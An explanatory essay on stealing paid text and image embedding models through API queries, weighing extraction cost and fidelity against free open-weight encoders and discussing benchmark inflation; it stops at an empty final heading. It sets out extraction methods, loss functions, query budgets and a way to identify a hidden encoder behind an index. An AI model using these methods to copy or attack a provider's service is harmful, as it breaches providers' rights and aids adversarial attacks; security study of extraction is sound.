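# Whether stealing embedding models still matters when open encoders match paid ones

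## What an encoder is and why anyone would copy one

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Engineers train the network so that inputs with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Search engines use encoders, and so do chatbots that look things up in a company's files. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell embeddings through paid services, where the customer sends text and receives vectors but never sees the network. Other developers publish open-weight encoders, whose weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) anyone can download.

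Outsiders can copy a paid encoder by sending it many texts, saving the vectors it returns, and training their own network to produce the same vectors. Security researchers call this model extraction and have studied it since 2016, mostly assuming that the copied model is worth stealing. That assumption looks weaker now that free encoders rival many paid ones on public tests.

### From text to a ranked list

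Text enters an encoder as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network gives each token a vector and revises it layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. The encoder then reduces these vectors to one. The Persian search encoder in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) keeps the last token's vector. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, averaged all the token vectors when they copied an OpenAI and a Cohere encoder for under $300. Developers then usually divide the result by its length, so that every embedding has length one and only its direction matters. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers whether the input is one word or several pages, and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 returns 1,024.

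To compare two embeddings, a search system takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. When both vectors have length one, the denominator in its formula is 1, so you can calculate it by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

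Suppose an encoder returned only two numbers for each text. Someone searches for "reset a router", and the query's embedding is q = (0.6, 0.8). The collection holds a guide to restoring a modem's factory settings, a = (0.8, 0.6), and a review of a woodworking router, b = (1, 0). The guide scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the review scores 0.6, so the guide ranks first, even though only the review contains the word "router". A real system does the same with perhaps millions of documents, computing their embeddings once and storing them in an index.

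An embedding's coordinates are meaningful only relative to the encoder that produced them. Rotating all three vectors clockwise by a quarter turn gives q′ = (0.8, −0.6), a′ = (0.6, −0.8) and b′ = (0, −1). The cosines between them don't change, so an encoder that returned these vectors would search equally well. But comparing the rotated query q′ with the original document vectors gives the guide a score of 0.28 and the woodworking review 0.8, which reverses the ranking. Each encoder has its own embedding space, so comparing vectors from two different encoders normally gives meaningless results.

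### How training arranges the vectors

Most search encoders get their arrangement of vectors from contrastive training. The developer gathers matched pairs, for instance a question and a passage that answers it, and feeds them to the network in batches of B pairs. For each query the matching passage is the positive, and the other B − 1 passages in the batch serve as negatives. The usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, goes by the name InfoNCE. For the i-th query in the batch it is

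$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + e^{s_{i2}} + \dots + e^{s_{iB}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(q_i,d_j)}{\tau}$$

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th query and dⱼ is the embedding of the j-th passage. Training lowers the average of ℓᵢ over the batch. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the right passage among those in the batch. The temperature τ, which *Yalda-Embedding* sets to 0.05, controls how much small differences in cosine similarity change that probability. Lowering the loss pulls each query towards its own passage and pushes it away from the others.

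In the toy search, the modem guide is the right answer. Dividing the scores of 0.96 and 0.6 by 0.05 gives 19.2 and 12, so the fraction is 0.9993 and the loss is about 0.0007, which leaves the network almost nothing to correct. If the woodworking review had scored 0.92 instead of 0.6, the loss would have been 0.37, about 500 times larger. This is why developers look for "hard" negatives, passages that look right but are not. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) surveys ways to find them. Good pairs and good negatives take effort to assemble. Someone who trains on the vectors a finished encoder returns can skip that work, because the vectors already reflect it.

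### Scoring a search

The standard score for a search encoder is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). A test collection supplies queries and marks which documents are relevant to each. In the version that *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives, a relevant document at rank i scores 1/log₂(i + 1) and an irrelevant one scores 0. The sum over the top ten is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of a perfect ordering gives a number between 0 and 1.

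Suppose a query has two relevant documents, and the encoder ranks them first and fourth. The first contributes 1/log₂2 = 1 and the second contributes 1/log₂5 = 0.431, so the DCG is 1.431. A perfect ordering would rank them first and second, giving 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. The nDCG@10 is therefore 1.431/1.631 = 0.877, which benchmark tables often print as 87.7. If the second document had ranked eleventh, the score would have been 0.613. *BEIR* (2021), a widely used collection of search tests, adopted nDCG@10 as its single measure partly because plain precision and recall ignore the order of the results.

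This kind of score depends only on the ranking, so the rotated encoder above would get the same nDCG@10 as the original on every query, even though its vectors are useless with the original's index.

### Copying through queries and stealing the weights

*StegGuard* (2023) describes two ways to steal an encoder. An insider can take the weights, and may then alter them slightly to hide where they came from. An outsider can use the paid service as any customer would and train a copy on its outputs.

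Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, treat copying a model from outside as an ordinary training problem. The outsider sends inputs x₁, …, xₘ, collects the answers y₁, …, yₘ, and chooses the copy's weights to minimise the total mismatch between its outputs and those answers. An encoder's answers are vectors, so the mismatch can be the distance or the angle between the copy's vector and the original's. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of their own large ones in the same way, which is called knowledge distillation. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes this from theft by who does it and for what purpose.

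Queries cannot recover an encoder's weights themselves. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In a network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, if you multiply everything flowing into one unit by a positive number and divide everything flowing out of it by the same number, the weights change but the behaviour does not. No set of queries can therefore tell the original network from the altered one. The most an outsider can hope for is a network that behaves identically, and even that can take exponentially many queries in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for networks with one hidden layer, given outputs in 64-bit precision. Commercial encoders are far deeper, and a customer can train only an approximation.

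### Accuracy and fidelity

The copier's purpose determines how good the approximation must be. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish thieves, who want to own a model that does the job without paying to develop one, from attackers on reconnaissance, who want a stand-in to study before attacking the original. Thieves care about accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the correct answer, while attackers on reconnaissance care about fidelity, the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included.

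These definitions come from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. For encoders, the natural equivalents are the copy's nDCG@10 and the average cosine between the copy's vector and the original's vector for the same text. A copy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, as the rotated encoder does. Its search results are as good as the original's, but the cosine between q and q′ is exactly 0.

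An accurate copy of an encoder is useful because its owner can inspect the weights. An attacker can use them to calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, find an input that makes the copy fail, and then try that input on the original. Tamber and colleagues point to a version of this attack on search, in which someone uses a stolen encoder to write passages that they hope will also rank highly under the original. Jagielski and colleagues add another use, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data.

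Fidelity is also harder to achieve than accuracy. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues trained image classifiers on an original's answers, with full knowledge of how it had been trained, and varied only the random choices made during training. Agreement with the original was 93.4% on ordinary test images, in a task where accuracy was about 90%, but fell to 67.1% on adversarial images, the ones a reconnaissance attacker cares about. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports that the best-equipped copies gave the same answer as the original 95% to 98% of the time when the original was correct, but matched its mistakes only 21% to 51% of the time. Copies therefore learn an original's correct answers much more readily than its errors, which doesn't hurt a thief but may seriously hinder a reconnaissance attacker.

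Encoders probably leak more than classifiers do, since each answer contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, while a classifier may return a single label. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) tested this on image encoders in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They used 200,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 1.2 million images. The copy's vectors supported 90.5% accuracy on a clothing-recognition task, against 91.9% for the original. Because they judged copies by accuracy on such tasks, the result is good evidence that encoders can be imitated with relatively few queries, but weaker evidence that the imitations are faithful.

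### When a copy is worth having

The motive for stealing a model is that copying one is supposed to cost less than building one. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested this claim for classifiers in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* and mostly rejected it. They gave an attacker some of the original model's training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker query the original on them. With a tenth of the images, the copy reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with the original's 95.5%, and with half it reached 92.1%. Extra queries on unrelated images helped a great deal when the attacker had almost no suitable data, but added at most 1.4% when the attacker already had half.

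They then held the images fixed and changed only the labels. One attacker trained on the original's full probabilities, another on only its predicted labels, and a third on the true labels, without querying the original. All three did about equally well and learned at about the same speed. The original was acting as a paid annotator, and often not the cheapest one. Shafran and colleagues put the price of commercial labels for all of CIFAR-10 at $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that sends 20 million synthetic images instead of real ones is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. They allow for exceptions such as medical data, where labels are expensive from any source.

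Copying makes sense when the copier lacks something that the original can supply more cheaply than any other source. That may be suitable data or a good model to start from. Experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues are relevant to both. They used generated images instead of real ones, and 45,000 queries instead of millions. Copies that began from a publicly available pretrained network agreed with the strongest original 74% of the time, compared with 51% for a smaller network trained from scratch. The two networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a good free model makes copying easier while leaving less reason to copy.

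The argument of Shafran and colleagues applies only partly to encoders. Price is hardly a barrier, because at OpenAI's $0.13 per million tokens a hundred-token passage costs about a tenth of their break-even figure. Suitable data is not scarce either, since a general text encoder accepts any text. Their point that an attacker could use another annotator instead holds only for some purposes. A person can label a photograph "frog", but nobody can write down the 3,072 numbers that a particular encoder would assign to a sentence, so anyone who needs those exact numbers has to get them from the original. Anyone who only needs vectors that search well can get them free from open-weight encoders. Shafran and colleagues explicitly exclude fidelity attacks, so their scepticism applies to theft but not to reconnaissance.

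This suggests judging each use of a copied encoder by how much better the holder does with the copy than with the best encoder anyone may download. That difference is the copy's added value. People who talk about "stolen" models tend to compare the copy with having no encoder, which inflates the figure. Comparing the copy with the original measures only how well the copying worked.

A copy trained to reproduce an encoder's vectors will seldom search better than the original, so if a free model matches the original on nDCG@10, the copy's added value is about zero or negative. The free model also comes with its actual weights and usually a licence, while copying may breach a contract. *Yalda-Embedding*, for example, builds a strong Persian search encoder on an open one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The motive to steal remains only where free encoders are still clearly worse, or where a company has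 tuned an encoder on documents that nobody else has.

Reconnaissance remains almost as strong a reason to copy an encoder when free ones match paid ones. A free encoder has its own embedding space, and its vectors often have a different number of dimensions from the original's. A faithful copy can turn a query into a vector that works with an index the original built, and a higher nDCG@10 doesn't bring a free encoder any closer to doing that. But how much a copy helps depends on how closely the attack needs it to match the original. A passage written to fool one encoder may also fool another if both learned from similar data and share the same weaknesses. In that case, the attacker could have built the attack on a free model without copying anything.

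## What a copy made through a paid service costs and how good it is

Nearly all the published evidence on copying commercial text encoders comes from a 2024 experiment by Tamber and colleagues, who copied OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 with only the access a paying customer has. Earlier work on text gave the copier an easier task. Tamber and colleagues report that a 2023 study led by Adam Dziedzic assumed the copier already knew the original's architecture and training data, which OpenAI's customers don't know.

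### Making the copies

The texts came from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries and passages from web pages. After removing passages that only repeated the beginning or end of another, Tamber and colleagues had about 8.4 million passages and 809,000 queries. They held back half a million of these texts to check progress during training, which left 8.7 million to train on. They sent every text to each service and saved the vectors.

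Each copy started as BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, in its base size (110 million weights) or large size (340 million). BERT's vectors have 768 or 1,024 entries and OpenAI's have 3,072, so Tamber and colleagues added a final linear layer, a matrix that converts the shorter vector to the right length. Customers of Cohere's service specify whether a text is a query or a document, so the researchers put "Query:" or "Document:" in front of each text to let the copies make the same distinction.

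Training then minimised the average cosine distance between the two sets of vectors:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i \cdot s_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|s_i\|}$$

Here tᵢ is the vector the paid service returned for the i-th text and sᵢ is the copy's vector for the same text. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors in every pair point in the same direction. Since all these vectors have length one, the squared distance between tᵢ and sᵢ is 2 − 2(tᵢ · sᵢ), so aligning their directions also reduces the distance between them.

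*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) recommends copying image encoders with a contrastive loss, which also pushes the copy's vector for one input away from the vectors for other inputs. Tamber and colleagues found that this did worse on text than a plain cosine loss. With 100,000 training texts from Cohere, the cosine loss gave an average nDCG@10 of 52.1 over six test collections, while the contrastive loss gave 47.1 at a temperature of 0.05 and 21.2 at 0.01. They did not tune the temperature carefully, so a better setting might narrow the gap, though the cosine loss has no temperature to tune.

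The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training a BERT-large copy took 268 hours on one GPU rented at $0.74 an hour, or about $198. The most expensive copy, trained on OpenAI's vectors, cost $286 in total. A BERT-base copy of Cohere's encoder took only 104 hours to train and cost about $145 in total. These totals cover one successful training run and leave out staff time and failed attempts. Cohere had also published its own vectors for the MS MARCO passages, so someone copying its encoder could have avoided most of the $68.

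### How well the copies searched

Tamber and colleagues tested each copy in three arrangements. In the first, the copy encoded both the queries and the passages, as it would if it replaced the service entirely. In the other two, it encoded only the queries or only the passages, and the original encoded the rest. The table shows nDCG@10 on a 0–100 scale for the BERT-large copies. The MS MARCO rows average two test sets drawn from the same collection as the training texts, and the BEIR rows average 17 collections from elsewhere.

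| Test and service | Original alone | Copy encodes queries only | Copy encodes passages only | Copy encodes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Cohere | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| MS MARCO, OpenAI | 71.7 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| BEIR, Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| BEIR, OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

On familiar material the copy of Cohere's encoder matched the original, and its lead of 0.7 is too small to mean much. On unfamiliar material both copies lost about 11% of the original's score when they did all the encoding. Tamber and colleagues were not surprised, because search encoders trained on MS MARCO alone had done badly on BEIR before. The average hides large differences between collections, as the scores of the copies that encoded both sides make clear:

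| Collection | Cohere original | Cohere copy | OpenAI original | OpenAI copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (evidence for factual claims) | 89.0 | 70.7 | 84.7 | 74.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 45.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 54.0 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two sources) | 70.7 | 67.3 | 69.7 | 54.6 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 42.1 | 36.9 | 54.7 | 40.0 |

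The Cohere copy lost 18 points on FEVER and 15 on ArguAna, and the OpenAI copy lost about 15 on both HotpotQA and FiQA. Cohere's encoder was much better than OpenAI's on ArguAna, and OpenAI's was much better on FiQA, but the two copies scored within about a point of each other on ArguAna and close together on FiQA. Training on web passages from MS MARCO seems to have transferred the general ability to search but little of what made each original unusually good at a particular kind of material. Tamber and colleagues suggest trying more varied training texts, which might have helped. The copies lost almost nothing on some collections, such as the news searches in Robust04, where the Cohere copy scored 53.9 and the original 54.1.

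A usable copy of Cohere's encoder could still be made on a much smaller budget. A BERT-base copy trained on 100,000 texts scored 67.5 on the MS MARCO tests. The score rose to 69.8 with 400,000 texts and to 71.4 with all 8.7 million, just above the original's. Training on 100,000 texts took about six hours of processor time and cost less than $5. The copies of OpenAI's encoder depended far more on the amount of data, scoring 59.4, 64.9 and 68.6 at the same sizes, compared with 71.7 for the original.

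Tamber and colleagues think Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's because they had guessed its backbone, the pretrained network its developers started from. Cohere had published its model's tokenizer, which was BERT's. The service's 512-token limit and 1,024-entry vectors also matched BERT-large. OpenAI's service accepts 8,192 tokens, which makes BERT an unlikely starting point. They therefore advise companies to start from a network that outsiders cannot guess.

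The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate it because the two services also differ in other ways, such as vector length. A linear layer that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 can only reach a 768-dimensional subspace of the larger space, so a BERT-base copy cannot reproduce vectors that use all of OpenAI's dimensions. It is unclear how much this matters, since OpenAI designed its vectors so that customers could shorten them and lose only some quality.

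Someone who only wants to search doesn't need the extra length. Tamber and colleagues found that the 768 numbers from before the linear layer did about as well as the full vector. For the copy of OpenAI's encoder, the shorter vectors averaged 53.8 over six collections, against 53.3 for the full ones. They have accuracy without fidelity, because they search well but cannot be compared with vectors from OpenAI's encoder.

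A copy of two services at once might have offered something that neither service sold. Joining Cohere's and OpenAI's vectors end to end raised the average score over those six collections to 62.6, from 59.1 for Cohere alone and 60.2 for OpenAI alone. A BERT-large copy trained on the joined vectors scored 57.7, higher than the copies of either service alone but lower than both services.

### The free encoder that was already better

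A few months before the copying experiment, the data company Snowflake released five encoders under a licence that allows commercial use (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Arctic-Embed*). Tamber and colleagues cite a score of 55.1 for one that started from a BERT-base-sized network, compared with the 55.4 and 55.0 that OpenAI and Cohere reported. These scores are average nDCG@10 on the retrieval part of MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), a public leaderboard.

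The free encoder was probably about five points better than the copies, with a third as many weights as the larger ones. It scored about the same as both paid services on MTEB, while the copies scored nearly six points below both services on BEIR. The free encoder's 55.1 can't be compared directly with the copies' 47.1 and 46.7 because the MTEB and BEIR averages cover different collections. Cohere's encoder, for example, scored 55.0 on MTEB and 52.8 on BEIR.

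Some of that lead may come from training on datasets that the tests also draw on. Merrick and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders partly on HotpotQA, FEVER and NQ (a set of Google searches), which all supply test collections, whereas the copies were trained only on MS MARCO. Still, anyone choosing an encoder in 2024 could get roughly the paid services' quality for free, while a copy made for $286 was weaker.

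Copying took much less work than building an encoder. Merrick and colleagues filtered about two billion documents down to 308 million matched pairs, trained on batches of more than 12,000 pairs, and then fine-tuned on about a million queries with chosen hard negatives. Tamber and colleagues needed one processor and batches of 256 texts. But anyone could also avoid that work by downloading a free encoder, which was a better replacement for the service than the copies made in 2024.

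### Searching an index that the original built

The queries-only arrangement matters to a company that has already paid to encode its documents with Cohere's encoder, because a faithful copy, unlike a free encoder, can search the resulting index. This arrangement also tests fidelity more strictly than the other two, since the rotated encoder from the toy search would fail completely.

When the copy of Cohere's encoder encoded only the queries and the original encoded the passages, the pair scored 51.9 on BEIR, against 52.8 for the original alone. On FEVER, the score was 70.7 when the copy encoded everything and 87.8 when it encoded only the claims, so nearly all the damage had come from encoding the passages badly. The OpenAI copy did much worse when it encoded only the queries, scoring 47.4 against 52.5 for the original, hardly better than when it encoded both sides. A copy can therefore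 work almost as well as the original with one company's index and poorly with another's, and 51.9 is the better of two results rather than a typical one.

An owner of an index might want such a copy to save money, to keep queries private, or to avoid depending on an outside service. The savings can be large for a busy site. In *Asymmetric Retrieval*, a post on the search company Vespa's blog, Thoresen and Seime calculate that a site handling 10,000 queries a second, of about 30 tokens each, sends roughly 777 billion tokens a month for encoding. That costs about $15,500 a month at $0.02 per million tokens, or about $101,000 at the $0.13 that OpenAI charged for text-embedding-3-large. A site with ten queries a second would pay about $15 a month at the lower price, and few such sites would bother to replace the service.

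The alternative to copying is to encode the documents again with a free model and discard the old index. This is a small burden for a collection the size of MS MARCO, since encoding all its texts through OpenAI cost $88. At that rate, a billion similar passages would cost somewhat under $10,000, which is less than a month of queries costs in Vespa's example. For an owner who still has the documents, switching encoders mostly means a one-time bill and some delay, although MongoDB's *MoE & Shared Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes companies as locked in to whichever encoder built their index.

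People who have the vectors without the text, or who can query another party's index but can't rebuild it, are much more tightly locked in to the encoder that built the index. A copy of that encoder adds real value for them, and many of them will be attackers. They would also need to know which encoder it was. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes a way to identify it when the documents are public and the encoder is on a known list of candidates. The attacker sends odd queries, such as random strings of letters, and rules out any candidate that would have returned a different set of documents. This works even if the attacker can't see the order of the results.

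### When the provider gives the copy away

Voyage AI now publishes an encoder that does the same job as a queries-only copy. *voyage-4-nano* has open weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its vectors share one embedding space with those of the company's three paid Voyage 4 encoders, according to the company's documentation, *Text Embeddings*. A customer can encode documents once with the largest paid encoder, then encode queries on its own machines with the free one. The free encoder has about 340 million weights, like the larger copies of 2024, but it accepts up to 32,000 tokens.

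An illicit copy therefore adds little for the owner of an index built with Voyage 4. It is less clear whether the free encoder matches the large one. Thoresen and Seime, whose company has built the arrangement into its product, write that quality holds up in medicine, code, finance and law, but they give no scores for mixing the two models. They also concede that using the largest model for both documents and queries gives the best results.

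The offer covers only indexes built with Voyage 4. Vercel, which resells access to the service, warns in *Voyage 4* that Voyage 3 used a different space, so customers with an older index must encode their documents again. A Voyage model also can't search an index built with an OpenAI or Cohere model. MongoDB, which owns Voyage AI, called the shared space an industry first, so owners of indexes built with other companies' models may have had no official equivalent.

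Training a small encoder to match a larger one's vectors has become ordinary engineering. In its LEAF project, MongoDB trains small query encoders to work with a larger model's document vectors, without labelled data. *NanoVDR* describes a text-only query encoder with 69 million weights that searches page images encoded by a vision-language model about 30 times its size. Training took less than 13 hours of processor time. Its developers compared six loss functions and recommend simply aligning the small encoder's vectors with the large one's, consistent with Tamber and colleagues' finding for the cosine loss.

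Publishing a compatible encoder also saves attackers from having to make one. Anyone can now inspect a network whose vectors lie in the same space as those of Voyage's paid models, without querying the service.

### Copies of image encoders

Researchers copied image encoders before commercial text encoders, and with far fewer queries. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) copied a paid encoder from Clarifai with 5,000 images, for $16. They then trained simple classifiers on each encoder's vectors to recognise digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The classifiers built on the copy reached between 95% and 102% of the accuracy of those built on the original. Training and testing the four classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60.

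The saving on queries came from a shortcut. An encoder trained on altered versions of the same picture returns nearly the same vector when someone flips the picture or changes its colours. Liu and colleagues therefore asked the service about each picture once and trained the copy to return that vector for the altered versions as well. Writing f_t for the original, f_s for the copy, A(x) for an altered version of image x and d for the distance between vectors, the copy minimises the average over all images of

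$$d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

where λ, which they set to 20, controls the weight given to the altered pictures. In a test on an encoder they had trained themselves, the original supported 80.7% accuracy on traffic signs. A copy made with 2,500 queries supported 79.2%, and dropping the altered pictures cut that to 51.5%. Asking the original about every altered picture took 252,500 queries and did no better than the shortcut.

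Liu and colleagues also trained an encoder on the same 2,500 pictures without querying anything, and a classifier built on it reached 71.4% accuracy. Querying the target therefore added about eight points, though the comparison leaves out any free encoder the copier could have downloaded. Liu and colleagues concede that copying two of their other targets, OpenAI's CLIP and an encoder from Google, has no practical relevance because both are public. As in the image-encoder test by Dziedzic and colleagues, the results are evidence of accuracy more than of fidelity.

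Sha and colleagues reported costs of about $12 per copy, against $55 to $61 to train the originals, which were small encoders they had trained themselves. The $12 assumes a price of $1 per thousand queries, taken from an Amazon service. Their contrastive loss raised accuracy on one test from 45.7% to 71.4% when the copier used pictures from a different source than the original's training set. It is unclear why the loss helped with images and hurt with text. Tamber and colleagues suspect that it hurt with text because MS MARCO contains many similar passages, and the loss pushes their vectors apart.

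### Newer services

No one appears to have published a copy of an embedding service launched in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed thefts of text encoders and named only the experiment by Tamber and colleagues and the 2023 study led by Dziedzic. Other recent research has copied different kinds of encoders. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) improved attacks on image encoders whose owners add noise to the vectors, and *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) trained copies of encoders for networks of linked data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) examined commercial text encoders, but to recover text from their vectors rather than to copy them.

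The silence is weak evidence that nobody copies these services, since a company that did so would have reason to keep quiet. It fits the idea that good free encoders have removed the main motive, but it also means that the prices and scores from 2024 may be out of date. A BERT copy cannot read more than 512 tokens, so it could not imitate a service that accepts 32,000, but a copier today would not start from BERT. On the page for its free encoder, Voyage AI credits Alibaba's Qwen team with the work that the encoder builds on. Tamber and colleagues advised companies to hide this kind of hint about a model's backbone. Anyone who wanted to copy the largest Voyage 4 model could start from the free one, whose vectors are already in the same space.

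## How closely open encoders match paid ones

By late 2026 the best free encoders had overtaken OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the two services that Tamber and colleagues copied in 2024. Whether they match the newest services from Voyage AI, Cohere and Google is less clear. Two comparisons from 2026 nearly answer this, but one tested the strongest free encoder against older paid services, and the other tested the newest paid services against weaker free encoders. Public leaderboards don't settle the question either, because developers can raise their scores without building a better encoder.

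### What MTEB measures

Developers usually advertise an encoder by its average score on MTEB, the leaderboard on which Snowflake's free encoder had matched those of OpenAI and Cohere. The benchmark began as a 2022 project by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who wanted to test more than search (MTEB, 2025). It has 162 tasks of ten types in more than 250 languages, according to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026). Besides search, the types include sorting texts into categories, grouping similar texts, matching sentences with their translations and judging how close two sentences are in meaning.

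The headline number averages all of these, so it can mislead someone who only wants to search. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's current paid encoder averages 69.9 on the multilingual version and Voyage AI's older voyage-3.5 averages 58.5. On the retrieval tasks alone, the scores are 70.0 and 64.0, so the gap shrinks from 11.4 points to 6.0. If each type of task counts equally, Google's overall average drops from 69.9 to 61.2, mainly because its encoder scores 2.9 on retrieval that follows detailed instructions.

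### How scores on public tests rise

Anyone can download MTEB's test data, and that gives developers two ways to score higher without improving the encoder in general.

Encoder developers can train on material from the same source as a test, as Merrick and colleagues did with Snowflake's encoders. To measure the effect on video search, Shanbhogue and colleagues trained the finished Gemini Embedding 2 a little further on the training portions of two video benchmarks, MSR-VTT and Vatex, using only thousands of examples. Its nDCG@10 rose from 68.2 to 76.1 on MSR-VTT and from 69.2 to 79.5 on Vatex, but fell from 55.9 to 55.3 on YouCook2, a video benchmark whose data they had not added. The extra training had fitted the encoder to the first two benchmarks, and a buyer who saw only those scores would have expected better video search in general.

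Developers can also raise an encoder's score on a public benchmark without training on any of its data, by building many versions, scoring each one, keeping the best and repeating. The researcher stephantul points out in *Evaluating static models on RTEB* that a developer may go through many rounds of this in private and disclose only the changes that worked.

Disclosure helps with the first problem. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, the rebuilt leaderboard shows whether a developer trained a model on benchmark data. Schechter Vera and colleagues went further, excluding from their comparisons any model trained on more than a quarter of the test data. Both measures depend on developers honestly reporting their training data, and neither shows whether a developer picked the best of a hundred versions.

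### RTEB's private datasets

The MTEB maintainers tried to solve this in October 2025 with RTEB, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark. It covers only retrieval, mostly in law, finance, healthcare and code, and its default measure is nDCG@10. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) lists 20 public datasets and 13 private ones. The maintainers published descriptions, statistics and a few sample items for the private datasets and ran those tests themselves. If an encoder did well on the public datasets and much worse on the private ones, it had probably been fitted to the public ones.

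The post by stephantul compares two small multilingual static encoders, which look up a fixed vector for each token and average them. Their MTEB averages were almost identical, at 47.23 and 47.24. They scored 23.2 and 24.5 on RTEB's public datasets, and 36.6 and 43.7 on its private ones, so the gap grew from 1.3 points to 7.1. The weaker encoder was trained to imitate a larger model's vectors, as a copier's network is, and the stronger one was trained on matched sentences. Two static encoders are thin evidence about large modern ones, but the result resembles what happened to the 2024 copies when they were tested on unfamiliar material.

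Both encoders scored higher on the private datasets than on the public ones, so the private tasks were probably easier for them. A drop in one encoder's score therefore means little unless other encoders' scores drop less. Some of the private material was also already public. According to Hugging Face's descriptions, one finance dataset draws partly on FiQA, a public collection in BEIR, and one legal dataset comes from a Japanese government website. Only the selection of queries and documents was secret, and an encoder may well have been trained on the underlying text.

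In 2026 MTEB's maintainers stopped showing the private scores. They changed the code to delete the "Private" column, rank encoders on the public tasks only, and replace the overall average with the public average. In a note on the *RTEB Multilingual* page, they describe the removal as temporary and refer readers to an announcement in the project's issue tracker. They give no reason in the note or the code.

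Hugging Face had acknowledged at the launch that the maintainers could see the private data, so the arrangement depended on their promise not to publish models trained on it. Some of the people involved also had ties to companies that sell encoders. One launch post author's Hugging Face profile lists Voyage AI among their organisations. Nothing in the code change connects this with the column's removal. Still, RTEB's ranking is now based on data that anyone can train on, which was the problem it was meant to solve.

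### Google's paid encoder and its free one

Google sells Gemini Embedding 2 and gives away EmbeddingGemma 2, a small encoder that its engineers trained partly on the paid encoder's vectors. Their papers report scores on three of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gemini Embedding 2 (paid) | EmbeddingGemma 2 (free) |
|---|---|---|
| MTEB, many languages | 69.9 | 61.4 |
| MTEB, code | 84.0 | 78.7 |
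| MSEB, searching text with spoken questions | 74.0 | 69.5 |

The papers may have used slightly different versions of the benchmarks, so small differences mean little, but the paid encoder leads by 4 to 9 points throughout. The free one uses only 271 million weights for text, and larger free encoders do better. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B* has 596 million weights and scores 64.3 on the multilingual benchmark, above the 63.8 that Amazon reports for its paid Nova encoder. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports an average over 37 tasks of 72.5 for the same Qwen encoder and 77.0 for the 8-billion-weight version.

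EmbeddingGemma 2 is also the best public record of engineers with every advantage imitating a paid encoder. Schechter Vera and colleagues first trained it mainly to reproduce Gemini Embedding 2's vectors, cut down to 768 numbers, on about 2.3 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. They then switched to training on matched pairs with a contrastive loss. For comparison, they also continued the imitation with about the same amount of computing. On MMEB-v2, a benchmark for images, video and documents, the extra imitation raised an intermediate version's score from 52.27 to 52.28, while contrastive training raised it to 55.46.

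Imitating the teacher stopped helping well before the small encoder reached its best quality. Schechter Vera and colleagues explain that the teacher's arrangement of vectors suits a larger network, and that contrastive training lets the small one find its own. After that training, EmbeddingGemma 2 no longer shares its teacher's embedding space, so unlike voyage-4-nano, it can't search an index that the paid encoder built.

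An outsider would also have to pay for the vectors. At $0.15 per million tokens, Google's standard rate for its previous text encoder, 2.3 trillion tokens would cost $345,000. The vectors used for the 2024 copy of OpenAI's encoder cost $88. The $345,000 is a rough upper figure, since Google's count may include repeated material and a copier could need fewer tokens. Still, it suggests that the 2024 copy, made for a few hundred dollars, was a much weaker kind of imitation than a provider can make of its own model.

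### Thirteen encoders on one search test

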